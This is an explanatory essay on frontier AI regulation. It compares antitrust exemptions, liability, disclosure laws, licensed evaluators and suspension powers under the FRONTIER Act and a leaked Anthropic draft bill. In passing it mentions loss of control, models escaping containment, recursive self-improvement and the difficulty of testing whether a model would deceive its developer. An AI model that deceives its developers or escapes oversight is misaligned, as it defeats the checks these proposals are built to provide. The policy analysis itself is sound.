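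In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. If labs can already hold useful talks under existing law, the case for an exemption depends on the slowdown itself, where the danger of a cartel is greatest. But "ruse" may be too strong, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma that sincerely wanted to slow down would also want legal protection.

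Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked them in November whether the law should treat an agreement to slow AI as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. They most often rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert warned of the "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought labs' incentives were so poor that government should regulate AI directly. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if labs coordinated without one. The Chamber published selected answers without names or a count, so they show the range of opinion better than its balance.

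Guidance could be a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. A letter can cover a single arrangement, and an agency can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. But guidance does not stop customers from suing, so a letter to Anthropic and OpenAI would not have prevented *Buist*. One of the Chamber's experts also worried that agencies would be weighing safety against competition, which the Supreme Court arguably ruled out in *Professional Engineers*. Guidance is therefore more useful for joint tests and warnings about threats than for a slowdown.

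Some labs favour a standard-setting body. Hassabis proposed one in July, and one of the Chamber's experts thought such a body could work within current antitrust law. A standard can require a result, such as passing a test, instead of a delay. A lab that finds a way to pass in 30 days while its rivals need 90 gains two months, so labs have a reason to invest in better safety work.

Standard-setting bodies can also serve their largest members. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an American fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube* (1988) that these efforts were not immune from antitrust law. Leading labs could use the same tactic in an AI standards body, perhaps against open-weight developers,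 if they supplied most of the people who understood the tests.

Government could also order a slowdown. If a law required every frontier lab to wait until its model passed a test, each lab would slow down by obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals. The law could also bind a lab that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Officials could also consider harm to outsiders, which an antitrust court cannot do under *Professional Engineers*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes legislation that includes speed limits.

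A government order removes the risk of an illegal cartel but adds the risks of government failure. Officials would need to know how fast is too fast, and they would get much of that information from the labs. In the earlier example, they should order the slowdown if the chance of a trillion-dollar accident is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%. At 0.1%, the slowdown would prevent only $1 billion of expected harm and leave society $1 billion worse off. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability that precisely. A private agreement has the same problem, and the companies making the estimate would also profit from the delay.

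## How can an imperfect market be compared with an imperfect agency?

Demsetz warned economists not to compare a real institution with an ideal one, but comparing two flawed institutions is harder. One way is to express the damage from each in the same units and choose the institution with the smaller total.

### Private disorder and state abuse

*The new comparative economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) builds a model around that idea. It divides the harm people suffer into disorder and dictatorship. Disorder comes from private parties and includes theft, accidents and monopoly prices. Dictatorship is the paper's term for abuse by the state, as when officials seize property, demand bribes or help established firms keep out competitors. An AI accident and an overpriced AI model both count as disorder, while the Civil Aeronautics Board's treatment of new airlines was a mild form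 of dictatorship.

A society can control business through market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation or state ownership. Each step along this range gives officials more power, which reduces disorder but creates more room for abuse. With invented figures for frontier AI, in billions of dollars a year, the choice might look like this:

| Strategy | Example | Disorder | State abuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
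| Market discipline | Labs follow their own safety frameworks | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lawsuits | Victims sue for damages | 7 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Regulation | An agency tests models | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| State ownership | Government runs the leading lab | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Regulation has the lowest total here. But if officials abused their powers twice as much, regulation would cost $9 billion and lawsuits $8 billion, so courts would be the better choice. Two countries facing the same danger from AI could therefore be right to choose different institutions. Djankov and colleagues use the term civic capital for a society's ability to keep both kinds of harm low. Sweden has so much of it, they write, that it could experiment with extreme laissez-faire or with socialism and still get decent results.

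An agency that is honest but slow or ignorant fits the model less well. It abuses nobody but leaves most of the disorder in place, so the "3" in the regulation row might be a 9. Compliance costs are also hard to assign to either column.

Djankov and colleagues would turn to regulators only when disorder is too great for markets and courts to handle. They think the case for regulation is strongest when one side has far greater resources than the other. Before 1900, Americans took most important commercial disputes to court. Then railways and other giant firms began to injure workers and passengers on a large scale, hire better lawyers than their victims could afford, and sometimes bribe judges. Between 1887 and 1917, regulators took over much of the courts' work. Djankov and colleagues think this was the right response, even though it also gave industries more to gain from capturing the state.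 Other scholars see some of the new safety rules for factories, mines and meat-packing plants as an attempt by large firms to burden small ones.

Someone who sues a frontier lab today faces a similar imbalance, since the lab may earn billions of dollars in a quarter and holds most of the evidence. But the model can't show how far along the range to go, because nobody has measured either column for AI. Almost any institution can also be called efficient in hindsight. Djankov and colleagues accept that many are inefficient, because conquerors imposed them or politicians chose them to stay in power.

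Some options combine lawsuits with regulation. A law can set specific duties and let victims enforce them in court. This makes lawsuits cheaper, because proving that a lab skipped a required test is easier than proving that it was careless. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify labs that volunteer and meet a heightened standard of care. Certified labs would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

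### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) identified four factors that decide the choice between courts and regulators: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

**Who knows the risk?** Liability lets a firm choose its own precautions, which works well if the firm knows more than officials do. A lab knows how it trained a model and what its internal tests found, so liability suits most everyday faults. But some of the knowledge relevant to catastrophic risks is outside the lab. An intelligence agency, for example, may know which hostile groups are looking for help with a biological weapon. For dangers that neither labs nor officials understand, such as how a much more capable model would behave, neither liability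 nor regulation has a clear advantage.

One test is whether a lab could pay for the harm it might cause. A lab that could not pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, and insurance is only a partial solution. In *The judgment proof problem* (1986), Shavell explained why such a firm may not want full cover. A lab with $5 billion that bought $20 billion of cover would be spending three-quarters of its premium on harm it could not have paid for itself. A law could require the lab to buy full cover, but if the insurer could not tell how careful the lab was, the lab might take even less care because the insurer would pay. A safety rule applies before any accident and does not depend on what the lab owns, so this test favours regulation for the largest harms.

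The chance that a lab will escape a lawsuit also favours regulation. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, investigators may never learn which model it was. If victims could trace and win only one case in four, a lab would expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm it did. A court could correct for this by multiplying damages by four, but a lab would then owe $80 billion for a $20 billion accident, and it might not have the money. The case for regulation is weaker when the victims are business customers, who usually know whose model they bought.

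One basis for comparison is what each system costs to run. Courts have little to do until someone is hurt, while a regulator must check everybody. Suppose ten labs each release four models a year and an official test costs $5 million per model. Testing would cost $200 million a year. If there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would lead to $2 billion in legal fees, those fees would average $20 million a year. Liability through the courts would then be $180 million a year cheaper to run, but that difference matters little if the expected harm is in the billions.

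Shavell concluded that society had mostly chosen sensibly in leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and directly regulating major hazards to health and the environment. By his tests, a coding agent crashing a customer's website looks like an ordinary accident, because the customer knows whom to sue and the lab can pay. A model helping someone start an epidemic looks much more like a major hazard, because the lab might be impossible to identify and could not pay for the harm even if it were found.

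Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because a regulator doesn't know how risky each firm is, and a firm that might avoid paying for the harm it causes takes too little care. For example, if a rule made every lab spend at least $50 million on testing, a lab that knew its model was unusually dangerous would still have a reason to spend more, because it could be sued. This is an argument against giving up too much liability in exchange for certification, as Ball's plan might. If the certifier overlooked a weakness that the lab knew about, the lab would have less reason to fix it.

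### The break-even calculation

Shavell's tests help with choosing the kind of rule, but not with deciding whether a particular rule is worth its cost. For that, let H be the expected yearly harm without the rule, f the fraction of it that the rule prevents, and C the rule's yearly cost. Then:

net benefit = f × H − C, so the rule breaks even when f = C ÷ H.

Suppose the rule costs $2 billion a year in compliance and delay, and another $1 billion because it weakens competition, so C is $3 billion. If H is $10 billion, the rule must prevent more than 30% of the harm to be worthwhile. The table also shows the result for a smaller and a larger danger:

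| Expected yearly harm | Break-even | Net benefit if the agency prevents 20% | Net benefit if it prevents 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 150% | −$2.6 billion | −$1.4 billion |
| $10 billion | 30% | −$1 billion | $5 billion |
| $100 billion | 3% | $17 billion | $77 billion |

Thequality of the agency affects whether the rule is justified only in the middle row. If the harm is $2 billion, the rule is not justified even with a perfect agency, whereas if the harm is $100 billion, even a poor agency is worth having.

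This helps explain why the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments. A long list of agencies' past mistakes is a good reply to someone who thinks the harm is $10 billion, but it should not persuade someone who thinks the harm is $100 billion unless it shows that the agency would prevent less than 3% of it. On the other side, frightening test results from a new model do not prove that an agency would prevent any harm.

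Many of the disputes over AI rules concern only one of the three quantities:

- **Harm:** whether a model could help start an epidemic, or whether agents could soon take over much of the internet, as Amodei fears.
- **Effectiveness:** whether a testing center with $10 million a year could find a hidden danger, or whether evaluators who hope to work for a lab would report one.
- **Cost:** whether official tests would shut out start-ups and open-weight developers, as Miller and Sacks argue.

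The three are not independent, however. A model that could do ten times as much damage might also be ten times as useful, so delaying it would cost more. If H rises from $10 billion to $100 billion and C rises from $3 billion to $30 billion, the break-even is still 30%. Winter and Bullock similarly argue that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Someone who counts only the catastrophes AI might cause will overstate the benefit of slowing it down.

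A rule's effectiveness can also be negative. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely overall, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. If a rule moved development to less careful labs abroad and so increased a $100 billion harm by 5%, it would do $5 billion of damage on top of its $3 billion cost. A larger danger therefore increases both the benefit of a rule that works and the damage from one that backfires.

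Some scholars go further and treat human extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of preventing it outweighs any finite cost. With an infinite H, the break-even falls to zero and the calculation stops being useful, because every rule that reduces the risk passes, whatever it costs, and every rule that increases it fails. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but reply that the possible benefits of AI may also be infinite. Anyone who argues from an infinite loss still has to show that a given rule would reduce the risk.

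### What American agencies have achieved

For evidence on effectiveness and cost, opponents of regulation can turn to the review of American policy by Winston (2006), *Government Failure versus Market Failure*. He estimated that flawed attempts to correct market failures cost the economy "hundreds of billions of dollars a year". His summary gives yearly losses for five policies, in dollars of the year 2000:

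| Policy | Yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Farm price supports | $3 billion to $12.4 billion |
| Tariffs and import quotas | $12 billion to $18 billion |
| Poor pricing and investment in highways | $23.9 billion |
| Poor pricing and investment in airports | $18 billion |
| Poor pricing and service in public transit | $9.2 billion |

These add up to between $66 billion and $82 billion. Much of his larger figure therefore depends on policies for which the summary gives no yearly amount. None of the five is a safety rule, and most of the total comes from transport that the government itself runs or funds. For safety and environmental rules, the summary mostly reports that they raise firms' costs. One exception is aircraft noise standards, which cost airlines $5 billion more than they were worth to homeowners.

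Winston is less hostile to regulating externalities than his overall conclusion suggests. He found that market power and poor information rarely cause large losses, because competitors appear and buyers learn. In the 1990s, for instance, drivers became more willing to buy cars with airbags after hearing about friends' experiences. But he accepted that pollution, hazardous waste and traffic congestion impose significant costs, and that government could reduce them efficiently. He objected that agencies usually ordered firms to use particular methods when a tax or tradable permits would have achieved as much at lower cost. A catastrophic AI accident is an externality, and people can't learn to avoid one from their friends' experiences. His review is therefore stronger evidence against detailed, inflexible AI rules than against AI rules in general.

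A weakness of the review is that costs are easier to measure than benefits. Winston acknowledged that antitrust law may deter collusion and that drug regulation may keep harmful products off the market, but said that nobody had confirmed either benefit with data. These benefits may still be large. He also had to judge which studies to include, and left out most government agency studies because he considered them unreliable. He looked for successes too, but found few.

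Defenders of regulation see a better record. An article in The American Prospect argues that American social regulation has cleaned up air and water and saved many lives. It acknowledges that regulation has also had serious failures, but says these follow patterns that legislators can learn to avoid, often by using market-like incentives. It agrees with Winston on the value of such incentives.

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as failure, since Winston's definition includes useful rules when a better rule was possible. *Government Failure and Market Failure* (Anthoff and Hahn, 2010) reviewed energy and environmental policy and concluded that few interventions are likely to come close to maximising net benefits, but that doesn't mean most of them do harm. A rule that prevents 80% of a $10 billion harm for $3 billion may not be the best available, but repealing it without a replacement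 would cost society a net $5 billion.

A different criticism is that Winston draws too sharp a line between markets and government. Hanser (2008), in *The Politics of Competition*, reviewed his book alongside a collection of essays whose contributors shared much of his enthusiasm for markets. They pointed out that every market depends on laws, such as those on property and contracts. Two of the editors wrote that attempts to create competitive markets "do not deregulate; they redeploy regulation". Hanser found that after 25 years of supposed deregulation in American telecommunications, the rulebook was about 600 pages longer. The choice is therefore between sets of rules. An AI market without a safety agency would still depend on courts to decide who pays for accidents and on copyright law to determine what labs may train on.

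Winston restated his position in a 2025 book. According to an extract in Econbrowser's *Clifford Winston* (2025), he thinks economists should pay more attention to how markets correct themselves over time, since governments rarely reform their failed policies. For example, if an antitrust case against a monopolist fails, a newcomer with better technology may still bring prices down. Something similar happened when OpenAI lost its early lead in AI. But the argument works much better for high prices than for catastrophes such as epidemics, because a market correction afterward comes too late for the victims.

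### When to wait for more information

The break-even calculation assumes that the harm is known, but officials may learn more about it by waiting. Suppose the expected harm from a new kind of model is equally likely to be $1 billion or $19 billion a year, and one year of experience will show which. A rule would prevent half of the harm and cost $3 billion a year. It would lose $2.5 billion a year if the harm is small and gain $6.5 billion if it is large, for an average gain of $2 billion.

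If government adopts the rule today and cannot repeal it for ten years, the expected gain is $20 billion. If it waits a year, it can choose to adopt the rule only if the danger proves large. It then has an even chance of gaining $6.5 billion a year for the remaining nine years, an expected gain of about $29 billion. Waiting is better, even though the rule passes the break-even test today.

Waiting was valuable only because the rule was hard to undo. If government can easily repeal the rule, it could adopt it now, gain $2 billion on average in the first year, and keep it only if the danger turned out to be large. That is worth about $31 billion, so acting now is best.

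The risk of irreversible harm is also a reason to act early. Suppose there is an additional 2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster in the first year, and the rule would halve that chance. Adopting the rule now would prevent another $10 billion of expected harm. Even a rule that nobody could repeal for ten years would then be worth $30 billion, slightly more than waiting.

Amodei used this reasoning in his June 2026 essay to explain why he had changed his mind about binding rules. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form those risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then could have required a lot of pointless work and missed the real dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy. He warned that if a company fixes a rigid list of requirements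 in advance, the ones that hardly matter could easily take up 95% of its compliance effort. Legislators also find it much harder to revise a law than a company does to revise its policy.

Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. Such laws cost little and produce information that legislators can use later. By June, Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities threatened banks and critical infrastructure. He now wanted government to be able to block dangerous models, but advised against going further until AI began to resemble nuclear weapons material more than an aeroplane.

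This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but the evidence is uneven. Mythos showed what AI can do in cyberattacks. Amodei's proposal also covers biological weapons and loss of control, though he wrote only that serious risks in those areas might follow soon. He could defend this by pointing out that some harms are irreversible, and waiting for equally clear proof of a biological risk might mean waiting for an epidemic. That is a good argument, but it departs from his earlier policy of waiting until the risks were clear.

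Some people think binding rules are overdue. Winter and Bullock describe critics who want, as soon as possible, either a law against AI research or a licensing scheme that allows only systems already proven safe. Amodei admitted that the early steps governments were taking in 2026 were at least a year behind the technology. On this view, it was a mistake in 2024 to assume that waiting would do little harm, because Congress can take several years to act. If a law takes three years to pass and the danger is two years away, legislators have to start before they have the evidence.

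Others think it is still too early. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation", in which government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. This view has some support, because technology has outpaced rules before. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. Similarly, Ball notes that many legal thresholds for AI models were set before "reasoning" models appeared. These models get much of their ability from additional training at the end, and the thresholds would have missed some that were plainly at the frontier.

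Winter and Bullock take a position between these camps. They would delay detailed rules but start preparing for them now, with almost no limit on spending. They argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

Suppose that spending $100 million a year on staff and testing would let an agency prevent 80% of a $10 billion harm instead of 20%. In a year when the country needed the agency, the improvement would be worth $6 billion, so the spending would pay for itself if the chance of needing it in any year were more than about one in sixty. Preparing this way also carries little of the risk of making rules early, because a government that turns out not to need the experts can stop paying them.

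## Which rule designs try to limit both kinds of failure?

Experts can find a danger, but someone must also have the authority to act on it. Proposed rules for frontier AI range from making labs publish documents to letting officials switch a model off. Stronger powers can prevent more harm, but they can also do more damage if officials are ill-informed or biased, so most proposals limit the regulator as well as the labs.

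### Disclosure duties

Disclosure laws address the information gap between a lab and everyone else. California's SB 53 is already in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has a comparable statute, SB 315. Anthropic endorsed the Californian bill, arguing that it would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier labs were already doing. Formalising these practices has some value when labs are racing, because a lab can drop a voluntary practice as soon as a rival gains on it. Under SB 53 a lab can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

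The EU's AI Act goes beyond disclosure. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Much of this information goes to the EU's AI Office and not to the public.

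A code of practice fills in the details of the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that the code is formally voluntary and that the European Commission's guidelines are not binding. However, the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and promises them "increased trust". Officials can revise a code faster than a statute, which helps when the technology changes every few months, but a company that doesn't sign has to work out for itself what the act requires.

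Evidence that disclosure changes behaviour is weaker than the popularity of disclosure suggests. The best-known example is Los Angeles, where restaurants had to display hygiene grades from 1998. In 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the case and found the same drop in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak just before the reform had raised the earlier figures, which made the later ones look like an improvement.

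Restaurant grades let customers compare kitchens, but each AI lab writes its own framework with its own risk levels, so buyers can't use the frameworks to rank the labs. Disclosure is cheap, however. If the documents cost the labs a combined $20 million a year and the expected harm is $10 billion, they need to prevent only 0.2% of that harm to break even. The main danger is that legislators mistake published frameworks for protection.

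### Regulating the company instead of the model

Many AI rules apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that it is better to regulate the company. They suggested covering companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. A lab's risks depend on how it secures its model weights, supervises its staff and uses unreleased models in its own research, and a rule about one finished model can miss these practices. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's controls and reserves as well as its individual loans.

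The approach suits harms that reach outsiders before any customer has seen the product. It also spares small firms and doesn't go out of date when engineers get more ability from less computing. But the supervisors would spend years dealing with the same few companies, which is how many agencies have come to adopt their industry's views. The rules also wouldn't cover a small lab with one very dangerous model.

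The main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines the two approaches. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Two higher tiers depend on the size of the company over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main extra duties |
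|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed evaluator |

Because a company must pass both tests to enter a tier, the bill shares SB 53's gap and would place only the lightest duties on a well-funded lab with no revenue.

The bill would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This would stop an agency from gradually extending its reach to start-ups. But if developers learned to build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, officials would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

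Registration under the bill differs from a licence because the bill gives nobody the power to reject a filing. A large developer must only file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it operates a frontier model. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out for decades, which it could not have done without the power to refuse them.

### Approval before release

Under an approval system, such as drug regulation, a company may not sell a product until the government has agreed that it is safe. Approval deals with both externalities and information gaps, because patients can trust an approved medicine without understanding the chemistry. Its typical failures are the delay and barriers to entry that critics of the FDA describe.

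Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA as well as a scholar of capture, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They found several places where the drug model fits badly:

- A drug is a fixed molecule. Developers retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools and give it new instructions after release, so it is hard to say what exactly the agency has approved.
- Drug trials estimate the odds of known kinds of harm in patients. For AI, nobody can list all the ways things could go wrong, let alone attach odds to them.
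- A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, while harm from an AI model can spread to people who never used it.
- One company usually answers for a drug. Several may share responsibility for an AI product, including the developer, the cloud provider and the firm that adapted the model.

Testing can also miss rare but dangerous failures. Suppose a model gives real help with a weapon in one conversation out of 10 million. Testers who hold 100,000 conversations have a 99% chance of missing it. If the public then holds a billion conversations a month, the model will give such help about 100 times a month. Testers can do better by searching for the dangerous cases, but then the result depends on their skill, and a pass is little evidence that a cleverer attacker would also fail.

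Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval. They thought governments could first learn from lighter rules and better tests, which might remove some of the obstacles. As of December 2026, no American or European law requires approval for frontier models. China comes closest. Companies there must pass a security assessment and register a public chatbot before launching it, but the assessment mostly covers banned content.

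### Outside tests with a power to block

Mandatory testing with a power to block lets developers release models by default but allows government to intervene if a test goes badly. In his June essay, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Government could block or reverse a release, but only for those dangers. The testers could be a public agency like the FAA or private organisations that government authorises and inspects. He also wanted protection against political favouritism, but the essay did not say how to provide it.

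The proposal addresses harm to outsiders and the public's ignorance of what a model can do, but it depends on tests that can find the danger. An agency could block too little to be useful, or it could repeat the FDA's mistake of blocking too much, with less data than the FDA has.

In November Amodei went further, calling for mandatory risk assessments, evaluators working inside the labs and a power to block risky training as well as release. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that one of the plan's five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without much human help. A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

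A fixed wait restrains a lab most when its research is moving too fast for people to supervise, and officials don't have to measure that speed. If a new generation of models takes 180 days to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by half. If AI cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. Officials do have to decide which models are "much stronger", though, and labs would have a strong incentive to dispute those decisions.

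Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even this is too little. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right about the time needed, no domestic rule in this section is sufficient, even if well drafted. In early December, Amodei's plan was still only a set of principles, and no bill in Congress contained a speed limit from Anthropic.

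### Private evaluators under licence

Government may not be able to hire enough people to test models itself. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of them. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, which a civil service has little incentive to do.

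Ball's version is voluntary, and developers who become certified gain protection from some lawsuits. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a similar scheme. The state would have designated private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defence in injury lawsuits. Critics objected to giving up liability in exchange for a private certificate. The bill stalled in committee and did not become law, but the idea of licensed evaluators reappeared in the FRONTIER Act without the protection for developers.

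Evaluators may compete for clients by being lenient. Suppose an evaluator has four clients of equal value and finds a problem that one of them would rather not hear about. If it reports the problem, it loses that client and a quarter of its business. If it keeps quiet, it keeps all four unless government finds out and revokes its licence. Keeping quiet is therefore more profitable if the chance of losing the licence is below 25%. With n equal clients, the break-even chance is 1/n, so an accounting firm with 1,000 clients would risk its reputation for one of them only if the chance of exposure were below 0.1%. Evaluators of frontier labs will have very few clients, so they need much closer supervision than accountants do.

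An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found a partial remedy for misleading audits. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. In the experiment, described by Esther Duflo and colleagues in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the regulator assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit, and their factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also far easier than measuring whether an AI model would deceive its developer.

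The FRONTIER Act adopts some of this. Evaluators would need a licence and would have to prove their independence from the AI industry. At least every six months, they would send a report to the government and the lab at the same time, so the lab couldn't ask for changes first. Officials could order a second assessment to check the first. They would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a remedy that the lab failed to carry out. But each lab would still choose its own evaluator, and a licensed evaluator would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity may be the only way to persuade anyone to take the job, but it gives evaluators little reason to be strict beyond the risk of losing their licence.

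The bill also sets an odd test for evaluators, under which protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to the public and carries $5 billion of expected harm, and a $100 million safeguard would remove $4 billion of that harm. The model passes without the safeguard, even though the safeguard would prevent far more harm than it costs. An economist would ask whether each further precaution was worth its cost. Officials could partly fix this through the minimum requirements for safety frameworks that the bill directs them to write.

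The first deadline for outside audits comes from the White House, not Congress. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows what the auditors must check. No statute requires compliance, and a company that fell out with the administration might have its audit judged more harshly. But the accord produced a deadline in just over two months, while the bills were still waiting for a vote.

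### Who may stop a model, and on what proof?

In October 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices leaked to the press. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a 37-page text, last edited on September 29, with blanks where some of the penalties should be. It and the FRONTIER Act agree on a good deal. Both put the Commerce Department in charge and require outside assessments about twice a year. Both define a catastrophe by the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53, and both give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger. They differ on who decides:

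| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce asks | The commerce secretary |
| Proof needed at first | A detailed case that persuades the court | The secretary's "preliminary determination" |
| Length | 45 days initially | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| When a judge looks at it | Before the suspension | After a final order |
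| How the judge treats officials' views | Without deference | Overturns the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful |
| Evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Need a licence |
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would normally give a lab notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger were too imminent. The lab would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show "adequate evidence". A final order would require a written finding, and each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to prison.

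Under Anthropic's draft, the court would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) relays an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model online. Calvin is right that this is lopsided. The government's lawyers would surely raise that danger, but a statute that lists only the harms of suspension could lead a judge to give them more weight.

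The right order of events depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Suppose suspending a model costs $50 million a day, and a dangerous model would do $1 billion of expected harm a day. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. A judge who had to be persuaded that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous would leave it online if that chance were 30%, at a net expected cost of $250 million a day. This example favours the order in the FRONTIER Act.

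The calculation changes if officials abuse the power. If a secretary used suspensions mainly to punish labs that had annoyed the president, perhaps only one suspended model in 50 would be dangerous. Each suspension would then prevent $20 million of expected harm a day and cost $50 million. The country would be better off if the secretary had to persuade a judge first.

Anthropic had reason to worry about this. Hashim calls the draft the work of a company that a capricious administration had targeted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and answers a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft. Cimino compared the procedure to how officials handle urgent workplace dangers and said that courts should guard such a substantial power against abuse, but he accepted that the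 bar could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. Mowshowitz answered that workplace dangers are ordinary, while some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so government should suspend first and argue afterwards. He added that government had in effect already done this with Anthropic's Fable 5, in "a terrible ad hoc fashion", and that a formal procedure would be an improvement.

Mowshowitz has the better argument about irreversible harm, but the FRONTIER Act leaves a gap in its protection against government failure. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, no judge would rule on whether the evidence had justified it. The lab's only hearing would be before an officer whom the secretary could choose. The secretary could not repeat the order without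 materially different facts, which limits the damage. But a single 45-day suspension is a serious threat to a lab that is about to launch a product or sell shares, and officials might get what they wanted just by mentioning it.

Evaluators matter even more under Anthropic's draft, because Commerce would need evidence that could stand up in court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A lab could still hire a different evaluator the next year. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects auditors who certify themselves to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Commerce could never set standards for these auditors either. Hashim does think the draft has better rules than the FRONTIER Act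 on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

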